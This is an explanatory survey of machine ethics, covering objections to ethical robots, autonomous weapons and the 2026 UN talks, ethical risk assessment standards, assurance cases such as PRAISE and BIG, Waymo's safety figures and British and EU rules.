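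This is a good argument against relying on ethical robots alone, but a weaker one against building them. A swindler who wants a competitive robot can program it without starting from an ethical one. The greater danger is probably a small change, malicious or accidental, to thousands of robots that people already trust. A model checker could catch a reversed score if the company runs it on the version it installs.

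### From five demonstrations to robots in 2026

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) found 48 ethical machines in the literature, counting designs that researchers had described in enough detail to build. Around the same time, Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations, all in laboratories and with very limited ethics. In one, a robot guarding a prisoner of war had to decide whether to answer an attack with violence. In another, a robot could refuse an instruction that would damage it.

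Several newer systems use the same ideas, often under other names. SLEEC@run.time (2026) is in effect a governor for a care robot, while Google DeepMind's robot constitutions (2025) use a language model to judge instructions. The systems most similar to the consequence engine are probably Geisslinger's planner for self-driving cars and the simulated cars that Li and Okhrin (2025) trained with a similar cost function.

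These systems can handle far more situations than the robot of 2014. But most of the evidence for their ethical behaviour still comes from simulations, benchmarks and short demonstrations, so it doesn't show how they would behave over years in someone's home.

### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made two deeper objections in 2015. They were writing about autonomous weapons, but both objections could apply more widely. One concerns codifiability, meaning whether rules can capture moral judgement:

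1. No list of rules can capture good moral judgement.
2. A machine can only follow a list of rules.
3. So no machine can reproduce good moral judgement.
4. It is therefore morally problematic to give machines decisions that require it.

The first premise is plausible. However carefully someone words a moral rule, there seems to be a case in which following it mechanically would be wrong. People who write SLEEC rules find this in practice, as each "unless" clause leads to another. Purves and his co-authors suggest that judgement takes more than rules, such as moral imagination or the ability to see a fact as morally important.

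The second premise looks much weaker now than it did in 2015. A computer follows instructions when it multiplies numbers, but its behaviour need not follow a list of moral rules. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually agreed with people's judgements about robot instructions even without a constitution. Some older systems also learned their principles, such as Susan and Michael Anderson's GenEth, which used cases where one action was more ethical than another and features such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy had numerical values. Winfield and colleagues report that five ethicists agreed with 75% to 100% of GenEth's decisions, depending on the subject. The most disputed subject was whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment.

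Purves and his co-authors could reply that a machine can match people's answers without exercising judgement. That may be true, but it is a different objection from the claim that machines will get cases wrong because nobody can write the rules.

Drawing the conclusion also needs care, because a machine with imperfect judgement could still do better than the person who would otherwise decide, who may be tired, frightened or prejudiced. Some decisions also don't need much judgement, such as whether to stop a robot arm when someone reaches into its path.

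The argument is strongest against the three designs above, because people have to write all of the machine's moral content in advance. It does not apply to learned judgement, but learned judgement is harder to verify.

### Can a machine act for moral reasons?

The other objection would stand even if a machine always made the right decision. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that it matters why someone acts, especially when they kill. Most people would object to sending a soldier who kills because he hates the enemy's race, even if he obeyed every law of war. A machine has no hatred, but on their view it doesn't act for moral reasons either, because it has no beliefs or desires. Killing by a machine is therefore morally worse in at least one respect than killing by a soldier who acts for the right reasons.

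The comparison with the soldier is one weak point. He is troubling because he has bad reasons, and it doesn't follow that having no reasons is just as bad. An artillery shell has no reasons, and people judge the officer who ordered it fired. The officer who deploys an autonomous weapon has reasons too. Purves and his co-authors need to show that the machine's selection of a target breaks the link between those reasons and the killing. This is more plausible for a weapon that searches a whole city for days than for one that attacks a single radar station.

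The objection also leaves open how much reasons matter. Most patients would choose a surgeon who cares only about money over a kind one who loses twice as many patients. If an autonomous weapon killed far fewer civilians, its lack of reasons would seem to matter little. The objection has almost no force against a car that brakes for a child, because the child only needs the car to stop.

Winfield and colleagues give a different answer to some critics who say their robots are merely "safety plus" machines. They reply that the intention behind an act makes it ethical, and that although robots have no intentions, an ethical robot embodies those of its designers. But by this reasoning an airbag would also be ethical, because it embodies its designers' good intentions. They also quote a moral philosopher who would allow the more modest claim, which seems right, that such a robot is "capable of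 attending to one kind of moral consideration", namely consequences.

### Are there good reasons to build moral machines?

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, put the burden of proof on the builders. By artificial moral agents they mean robots that reason about morality without a person's input at the time, in a way that goes beyond safety. They reject each of the reasons that researchers have given for making them:

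| Reason for building them | Objection |
|---|---|
| Robots will inevitably need moral reasoning | A machine can work where lives are at stake without having a moral role |
| They will harm fewer people | Safety features and limits on use already deal with dangerous machines |
| Engineers can't foresee what complex robots will do | Then use them only where surprises do no harm |
| The public will trust them | It is inconsistent to expect a machine to be both unpredictable and trustworthy |
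| They can refuse immoral requests | Refusals limit people's freedom, and the right answer depends on context |
| They will reason better than people | There is no agreed standard for "better", and people may lose their own moral skills |
| Building them will teach us about morality | Ethical theories have little to do with how people actually reason |

They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, and would rather call robots like Winfield's "safe".

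Their reply to the claim that machines that weigh ethics are inevitable is convincing. They give the example of Corti, software that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but it only informs the human operator, who makes the decision. A therapy dog likewise needs good training to work in a care home, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics.

The reply about complexity is weaker. It uses the example of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, whose surprising moves hurt nobody because it can do nothing but play Go. A self-driving car or a home robot is useful because it can work in places that nobody has fully described, so restricting it to safe surroundings may mean giving it up. AlphaGo also shows that people can trust an unpredictable machine, since they can rely on its next move being legal without knowing what it will be. People could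 trust a robot in the same way if engineers could guarantee that it would stay within the limits that matter.

Some of the critics' own examples seem to count against their argument. In one, a woman tries to escape a violent partner by car, but the car won't start because its breathalyser detects alcohol. The critics use this to show how hard it is to program the right answer. But the breathalyser is a simple safety device of the kind they prefer, and it traps her because it can't take account of the danger she is in. In another, an elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. The robot will either fetch it or not, so leaving out moral reasoning only means that a designer makes the decision in advance, for every customer.

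The philosophers Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied in 2021 that there are strong reasons to keep developing artificial moral agents responsibly. They expect robots in rich social settings to need moral skills. They advise researchers to ask whether a particular kind of agent makes sense in a particular setting, rather than make blanket arguments for or against all such agents.

This approach seems better, although regulators would have to do more than they would under a moratorium. It would probably permit a care robot that notices a patient's distress and calls a nurse. A robot that overrides a competent adult's choice of drink would need a much stronger case. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are still right that the builders should have to make that case, and that calling a product "moral" can lead people to think it cares about them.

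### Could an autonomous weapon fight more lawfully than a soldier?

Weapons are the hardest setting because the machine is designed to harm people. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the UN describes autonomous weapons systems as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention.

Arkin thinks such weapons could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Routledge, which publishes his 2009 book on the subject, describes the aim as robots that "outperform human soldiers in their ethical capacity". A robot feels no fear or anger and doesn't want revenge. It doesn't need to protect its own life, so it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot first. Arkin also cites a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which fewer than half agreed that all civilians should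 be treated with dignity and respect.

Human soldiers do commit crimes that a robot would have no motive to commit. But the ability to hold fire without risking a soldier's life doesn't depend on autonomy, because a remotely controlled drone offers it too. And a lower rate of wrongful deaths per attack need not mean fewer wrongful deaths overall. If autonomous weapons halved that rate but made attacks cheap enough to triple their number, wrongful deaths would rise by half.

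The main technical problem is discrimination, or telling fighters from civilians. Suppose that one person in 100 in a town is a fighter, and that a weapon's software correctly classifies 99% of fighters and 99% of civilians. Among 10,000 people, it would label 99 fighters and 99 civilians as fighters, so half of its targets would be civilians. Human soldiers also have to pick out a few fighters among many civilians, but they can use context, such as noticing that a man with a rifle is guarding his goats. Software may learn to use more of this context, but an enemy will try to deceive it, and a fighter who is surrendering or wounded may look much like one who isn't.

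The difficulty is much smaller for some targets. Few civilian objects look like an incoming missile, so a ship's defences can fire at missiles automatically with little risk of this kind of mistake.

Proportionality is even harder, because it compares civilian deaths with military advantage, and these have no common unit. A commander could set a limit on civilian harm before the mission, and a governor could enforce it. But destroying a bridge may lose its military value if the enemy retreats an hour later. The governor would then enforce an outdated judgement unless somebody updated it.

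Better technology can't answer the objection from dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine which can't understand the value of a life should not decide to end one. Anyone who makes this objection has to explain why death from an autonomous weapon is less dignified than death from a shell fired by someone twenty kilometres away. The best answer is probably that someone should at least consider whether to spare the people in danger, and that with an autonomous weapon no one can do so at the moment of attack. But if such weapons did kill fewer civilians, rejecting them for the sake of dignity would mean that more civilians die, and those people might reasonably prefer survival to a more dignified procedure.

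Sparrow's responsibility gap is widest when a weapon chooses its own targets. Under Arkin's design, the operator accepts responsibility before a mission, and military lawyers review certain decisions afterwards. This would leave a useful record, but accepting responsibility doesn't give the operator control over what the weapon later attacks. A fairer rule would hold commanders responsible for deploying a weapon without good evidence of how it would behave.

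Together, these objections make a strong case against autonomous weapons that seek out individual people where civilians live, because distinguishing combatants from civilians is hardest there and mistakes can't be undone. None of the objections shows that every autonomous weapon is wrong.

### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. A group of government experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on possible elements of an agreement and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. In a transcript of a meeting the following week, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair lists what the experts agreed on, including a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk,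 and provisions on responsibility. The elements also require that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances.

Despite the agreement, states still differed widely. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia said that existing law was enough and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. If each state can decide this for itself, a requirement for human control may not rule out much.

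The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without an agreement to negotiate a treaty. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The states gave the experts a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding.

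The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states as supporters of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but JURIST describes the same 98 as either supporting one or being open to negotiating one. Either way, a few powerful states can block the rest as long as the talks require consensus.

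The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (3 December 2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban is clearer than a general demand for human control, and engineers could design systems to comply with it. It would be harder to draft for vehicles, which usually have people inside.

Verifying it would be harder still. A drone that waits for a person's approval and one that attacks by itself can have the same cameras, motors and explosives and differ only in their software. An army could remove the approval step with an update hours after the drone passed inspection.

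## Ethical risk assessment, assurance cases and approval

Somebody has to decide if a robot is good enough to use, whether it follows written rules or weighs its options as it runs. Safety engineers have made such decisions about aircraft and oil platforms for decades. They list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious each problem is, reduce the worst risks, and write down why the rest are acceptable. Researchers have extended this method to harms other than physical injury, such as a child coming to believe that a toy loves her.

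### Ethical hazards in BS 8611

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, in 2016 and revised it in 2023. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues call it almost certainly the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics in *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (2022). The standard adapts three terms from safety engineering. An ethical harm is anything likely to damage psychological, social or environmental well-being. An ethical hazard is a possible source of such harm, and an ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard.

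The 2016 edition lists 20 hazards under four headings:

- **Societal**, such as deception, loss of privacy, addiction and unemployment
- **Application**, such as misuse, or a robot that learns to do things outside its remit
- **Commercial and financial**, such as unequal access to robots
- **Environmental**, such as the effects of making and running them

For each hazard, designers judge how serious the risk is, choose a measure to reduce it, and check that the measure works. According to BSI (2023), the revised edition of BS 8611 updates the hazard table and parts of the guidance to make ethical risks easier to identify. It leaves physical safety to other standards, although BSI also counts physical hazards as ethical hazards. BS 8611 is only guidance, so companies don't have to follow it.

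### A talking bear and a toy that needs calming

Winfield and colleagues tried the method on RoboTed, an imaginary teddy bear with cameras for eyes, a chatbot and an internet connection. It tells stories, recognises its owner and lets parents watch and listen from elsewhere. These are some of the risks they found:

| Hazard | Risk | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| The child plays with the bear obsessively | Medium | The bear says it needs to sleep |
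| The child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | The bear avoids words that suggest feelings |
| The child can't tell whether her parents are listening | High | The bear signals when they are, and uses their voices |
| Parents rely on the bear to mind the child | High | Remove the child-minding function |
| Nobody can work out what caused an accident | High | Build in a secure data recorder |

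The first two changes conflict. A bear that "needs to sleep" will seem more alive, so a measure against addiction may add to the deception. A plain time limit would avoid this, though a small child might find it harder to accept. Designers can easily miss such conflicts if they consider hazards one at a time.

Winfield and colleagues also assessed a real toy, Purrble, which helps children manage their emotions. It vibrates like a racing heart until the child strokes it, then purrs. Its software is little more than a counter that might add one point for a touch on the back and subtract 20 if the child turns it upside down. The toy has no camera or internet connection, so they found no privacy risks. But they found that a child could come to depend on it and become anxious when the batteries ran out or a sibling took it, even though it is meant to reduce anxiety.

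These assessments led to specific design changes, which most lists of ethical principles do not. But the risk levels are the assessors' own judgements, and there is no agreed way to measure how much a child over-trusts the bear. Some of the hazards weren't in BS 8611, and the team found them because it included psychologists and ethicists as well as roboticists. The paper advises companies to involve a wide range of users and to repeat the assessment as the product changes.

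### Starting from values with IEEE 7000

The engineering body IEEE takes a different starting point in its standard IEEE 7000 (2021). Designers first find out what people care about, and then work towards technical requirements. In outline, they do this:

1. Describe how the system will work and whom it will affect, including people who never chose to use it.
2. Ask those people, or their representatives, what good and harm the system could do, how it might change people's character and habits, and which of their moral principles it might affect. These questions come from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics. The team can add questions from local ethical traditions.
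3. Group the answers under core values, and record what each value means for this product.
4. Rank the values and get the company's leaders to commit to the ranking.
5. Turn the values into ethical requirements, and then into features that engineers can build and test.

Suppose a company is designing a home robot for older people. A daughter wants to see video of her mother every morning, but the mother doesn't want anyone watching her. The team might record privacy as a core value and require that relatives can learn whether the mother is up without seeing her. The technical requirement could be for the robot to delete its images and send only a short message.

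A hazard list would probably have produced "loss of privacy" much faster, but the interviews also show that the daughter needs reassurance rather than video. The result depends heavily on whom the company invites and who ranks the values. If the daughter is paying, the company may be tempted to put her wishes first.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Some risk remains after any assessment, so engineers need a rule for when to stop reducing it. In Britain, the usual rule is to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company can reject a safety measure only if the measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

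Suppose better sensors for a warehouse's robots would cost £300,000 and prevent injuries valued at £200,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the sensors. Under ALARP, the warehouse would probably have to buy them, because the cost is not grossly more than the benefit.

This protects people better than a simple cost-benefit test, but it doesn't settle who should bear the remaining risk. Menon and Alexander point out that guidance outside the nuclear industry offers little advice on how to balance one risk against another, and requires only that the overall risk be ALARP. This allows risk transfer, in which the total risk falls but one group's risk rises.

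Menon and Alexander describe several ways to balance risks, which an example can make clearer. Suppose a city has 100,000 car users, 100,000 pedestrians and 100,000 cyclists. Human drivers seriously injure 100 of them a year, and the city can replace those drivers with one of three self-driving fleets:

| Serious injuries a year | Human drivers | Lowest total | Fairness in improvement | Fairness in outcome |
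|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car users | 60 | 20 | 52 | 22 |
| Pedestrians | 30 | 15 | 22 | 22 |
| Cyclists | 10 | 15 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 76 | 54 |

The fleet with the lowest total halves the number of injuries but makes cycling 50% more dangerous. Fairness in improvement means reducing every risk by a similar amount, here eight injuries per group. Every group benefits, but 26 more people are injured each year than with the lowest total. Fairness in outcome means reducing the largest risks first, to bring the groups' risks closer together. Cyclists' risk stays the same, and this approach results in only four more injuries than the lowest total. With these figures, fairness in outcome looks like the best choice.

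Menon and Alexander suggest that fairness in improvement may amount to imitating human drivers, so that each risk keeps its share of the total. That doesn't follow from their definition, because equal absolute reductions cut the cyclists' share from 10% to under 3%. Keeping the shares constant would require equal percentage reductions.

The size of each group matters too. If the city had 600,000 car users and only 10,000 cyclists, each cyclist would face a risk of one in 1,000 and each car user one in 10,000. Fairness in outcome would then give priority to the cyclists, although they have the fewest injuries. Engineers therefore have to agree on whether to count injuries per group, per person or per mile before they argue about fairness.

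Menon and Alexander also consider accepting more risk now to save more lives later, for example by releasing self-driving cars early so that they improve sooner. They would use this approach only to adjust one of the others, because a company might be unable to show that today's risk is ALARP. Also, the people injured in the early years would mostly not be the people saved later.

### What Waymo's average leaves out

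Waymo has the best-known safety record of any self-driving fleet. The company cites an 82% reduction in injury crashes, a figure from its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

Earlier figures suggest that this average doesn't hide a large transfer of risk to people outside the car. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation by Britain's Department for Transport, cites Waymo's results for 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Injury crash rates were lower than human drivers' by 92% for pedestrians and by 82% for both cyclists and motorcyclists. If these figures are roughly right, all three groups are much safer around Waymo's cars.

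They could still miss an increase in harm to a smaller group, such as road workers. Suppose human drivers would have injured 1,000 people, ten of them road workers. If a self-driving fleet injures 20 road workers and 160 other people, total injuries fall by 82% but injuries to road workers double.

Detecting the problem from injuries alone could take years. If human drivers injured one road worker every 200 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would have about a one-in-four chance of injuring none in 270 million miles. Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes many times in 2026, but those incidents injured nobody, so they don't appear in a count of injury crashes. The figures up to January 2025 also predate Waymo's public freeway rides. A regulator that wants to protect road workers would learn more from counting how often the cars enter closed lanes.

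### The PRAISE argument

People deciding whether a city should have robotaxis care about privacy, jobs and who benefits as well as injuries, so even complete injury figures wouldn't be enough to decide. Engineers can bring these concerns together in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use and setting. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases of this kind after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988.

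Menon and Alexander proposed an "ethics case" to go with the safety case. Its main claim is that the machine's behaviour is ethically appropriate for its intended setting. Developers have to show that they followed professional ethics, specified how the machine should behave, designed it to do so, tested the result, and reduced any remaining conflicts as far as reasonably practicable. Because the claim is about the machine's behaviour, a robotaxi that drove considerately could pass even if it put taxi drivers out of work.

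Porter, Habli and colleagues (2023) cover such wider effects in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. The top claim of their template, PRAISE, is that using the system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in its intended context. They mean that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. An objection counts only if it is reasonable once the person making it takes other people's interests into account.

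Four branches support the top claim. Porter and colleagues illustrate them with an imaginary robotaxi service that runs from a city's main railway station:

| Branch | What the company has to show | Robotaxi example |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | The groups that should benefit do benefit | Easier travel for passengers, cleaner air for residents |
| Non-maleficence | The service does no unjustified harm | Crashes, stress, and cameras that film pedestrians |
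| Human autonomy | The service doesn't unduly limit people's control over their lives | A lone passenger at night who doesn't want to share with a drunken stag party |
| Justice | Benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are fairly shared | Taxi drivers who lose work and get nothing in return |

Each of the first three branches produces a table of effects for every group, including passengers, residents, workers, the companies and the council. The justice branch combines these tables and comes directly under the top claim. It has three steps:

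1. Look for unacceptable combinations, such as a group that bears risk and gets no benefit, or one that gets a tiny benefit and no compensation. If the company can't remove them, it shouldn't deploy the service.
2. Check whether the service makes existing inequalities worse. Disabled people may be unable to use the taxis, for instance, or poorer residents may have to go further to find affordable transport.
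3. Have the affected groups and a team of specialists discuss the remaining trade-offs.

In the earlier example, the fleet with the fewest injuries overall might fail the first step because of the extra danger to cyclists. The city could perhaps make it pass by building protected cycle lanes, which would compensate cyclists better than cleaner air because they reduce the risk itself.

Transparency supports all four branches and covers both how the machine works and why people made particular decisions about it. If the taxis often failed to give way at certain junctions, investigators might need to know why the company had changed the training data. Porter and colleagues borrow the philosopher Paul Grice's standards for good communication, which require information to be sufficient, true, relevant and clear. They warn that a company could use excessive information to distract people from bad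 intentions.

### Settling trade-offs by reflective equilibrium

For the final step of the justice branch, Porter and colleagues propose reflective equilibrium, a method most closely associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Burton and colleagues would use the same method to review a car's specification. In Porter and colleagues' version, the people affected take part as well as the specialists. Everyone involved adjusts their principles and their judgements about the case, such as "it would be wrong to leave the taxi drivers with nothing", until all of them can accept the result.

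In the robotaxi example, agreement might depend on the council publishing air-quality data and reconsidering the service if the air gets worse. The company might have to guarantee passengers' privacy, and taxi drivers might get retraining.

McDermid, Burton and Porter (2023), in *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable*, work through a more detailed case. A hypothetical city wants to replace 50 diesel buses with self-driving electric vehicles and considers three fleets:

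| | Small cars | Small cars and buses | Shuttles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 500 cars | 250 cars, 25 buses | 175 shuttles with eight seats |
| Safety rank | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Carbon dioxide per day | 11.3 tonnes | 21.8 tonnes | 11.5 tonnes |
| Transport for large families | Much worse | Worse | Better |
| Freedom of choice for people travelling alone | Much better | Better | Worse |
| Freedom of choice for disabled people with parking permits | Much worse | Worse | Worse |
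| Jobs for bus drivers | Much worse | Worse | Much worse |

The shuttles do best on most measures, but they are bad for bus drivers and for people who don't want to share with strangers. McDermid and colleagues suggest retraining the drivers, letting disabled permit holders drive into the centre, and adding small cars for people who prefer to travel alone. The small cars have much worse crash-test scores than the shuttles, so people who choose them would accept more risk in return for more freedom. That seems fair as long as they know about the risk and can easily take a shuttle instead.

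This kind of discussion can produce a better option than any on the original list. It can't guarantee agreement, and a different group might settle on a different fleet. Porter and colleagues also worry that the discussion could become a forum for the rich and powerful, who might reject any plan that doesn't put them first. They want the most vulnerable groups to be adequately represented, and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on what everyone could accept. Somebody still has to decide when a person who keeps objecting has become unreasonable, and a council probably has a better claim to do this than the company that wants to run the taxis.

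### York's BIG argument

PRAISE came from the University of York, where the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (2025) launched a broader version in March 2025. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* as "Balanced, Integrated and Grounded". "Balanced" means that it considers safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. "Integrated" means that it connects those concerns to the technical evidence, and "grounded" means that it builds on established safety practice.

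BIG fixes a practical weakness of PRAISE, which describes the ethical argument in detail but leaves most of the engineering to other documents. With BIG, a reviewer should be able to trace a claim about fairness to pedestrians to the tests of a particular detector.

General-purpose AI makes that harder. Unlike a pedestrian detector, which has one task, a language model can do thousands, and its developer may not know which of them a hospital or carmaker will use. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) apply the BIG argument to such models in safety-critical settings, including medical chatbots and software that explains a self-driving car's decisions. They warn that these models can be too complex for assurance methods designed for a specific context.

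The Centre for Assuring Autonomy offers a case study of an imaginary robotaxi alongside PRAISE. When Porter and colleagues proposed the template, they wanted to see whether people could complete it for real systems, whether it revealed problems that other methods missed, and whether it led to fairer designs. Those are sensible tests, but the case study can't show whether the template passes them because the robotaxi isn't real.

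### Can developers judge their own machines?

People who have to argue that a machine is acceptable tend to look for evidence that it is. This tendency, called confirmation bias, can be deadly. In 2006, a Nimrod aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

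The usual defence of assurance cases is that a written argument at least gives critics something to attack. A company can also pay somebody to write the case against its machine, which would probably help more than asking the original authors to be objective. Independent review is useful too, but only if the reviewer checks the case properly. Haddon-Cave criticised the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case for failing to do so.

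A related problem is that the developer normally writes the case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which proposes safety cases for the most capable AI models, acknowledges the criticism that they can give a false sense of assurance, because a good one is very difficult to write or review. Developers have to be involved because they know the system best, but they also want to sell it, so a regulator should choose the reviewers and let them run their own tests.

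The evidence may also be too weak to support the claim, even when everyone is honest. McDermid and colleagues' safety ranking, for example, puts the fleet with buses last, mainly because a bus does badly in a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. But the paper assumes that a bus carries 20 people on average and a shuttle five, so shuttles have to drive four times as far to carry the same passengers, and pedestrians would meet four shuttles for every bus replaced. The crash-test scores can't show which fleet would injure fewer people, and the correct ranking might well be the reverse.

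Other evidence has similar limits. A proof that a robot's rules don't conflict doesn't show that the robot will treat people well. Porter and colleagues admit that nobody has settled how to measure psychological harm or limits on autonomy, and suggest recording the uncertainty in the tables. A company should also weaken its main claim to reflect that uncertainty. It might claim only that a small trial is acceptable for six months, with stated conditions for stopping it.

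The researcher Luke Munn makes the more general criticism that ethical principles for AI are meaningless, isolated from engineering and toothless. Porter and colleagues have a good reply to the first two charges, because PRAISE defines its terms and requires evidence about a particular system. Their reply to the third is weaker. They expect ethical frameworks to influence regulation, but until a regulator demands an ethics case, a company can stop writing one whenever it is inconvenient.

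### Britain's careful and competent driver

Approvers currently ask for much more evidence about safety than about ethics in general. Britain's standard for self-driving cars, the "careful and competent" driver, is also the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. That standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers in general therefore doesn't directly show that they meet the British standard.

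In June 2026 the government published a draft statement of safety principles, which ministers would use to decide whether to authorise a self-driving car. The consultation ran until 9 September, according to *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). Among other things, the ten principles require cars to obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, behave predictably and stay within the conditions they were designed for. Any comparison with human drivers must use suitable British data, so a good safety record in Phoenix wouldn't be enough by itself.

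The government chose to assess behaviour rather than set a target such as "50% fewer collisions". *Automated vehicles* explains that small trials can't produce enough data to test such a target, and that collision figures arrive too late to help with the first authorisation. Britain's driving test agency has already helped adapt the framework its examiners use for learner drivers. This approach makes sense for judging manoeuvres such as overtaking a cyclist, but an examiner who watches a car for a few days is unlikely to see a fault that appears once in a million miles.

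The sixth principle, which matters most for risk transfer, is that cars should improve road safety for everyone and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The draft doesn't define "disproportionate". In the three-fleet example, the fleet with the lowest injury total prevents 55 injuries to car users and pedestrians but causes five more to cyclists. A manufacturer could argue that five more injuries are proportionate when 55 are prevented, while a cyclist could reply that any increase is disproportionate when everyone else gets safer. The second reading seems closer to the government's stated aim of improving overall safety without making any group less safe.

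The law also requires an annual report on how the cars perform. Separate figures for each group would make the sixth principle much easier to enforce, especially if they included near misses.

A draft UN regulation would make safety cases part of the approval process. Manufacturers would have to present claims, arguments and evidence that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk, and inspectors would also examine how each company manages safety. The regulation would not require an ethics case like PRAISE. In June 2026 the British government expected it to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

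### European rules for robots and high-risk AI

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers many industrial and service robots, but not ordinary road vehicles. Manufacturers must assess hazards that could arise as a machine's behaviour changes through learning. If a learning component performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when someone comes near, an independent body must check it. Manufacturers must also consider the psychological stress of working with a machine. This brings one of BS 8611's concerns into law, but the regulation is mainly about physical safety.

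The EU's AI Act goes further because its duties for high-risk systems also protect fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. Companies will have to manage risks throughout a system's life, check their training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Many will be able to assess their own compliance, so the doubts about developers judging themselves apply here too.

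Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as software for choosing job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own safety laws. In general, a company that puts a system on the market before the relevant date has to meet the duties only if it later significantly changes the design.
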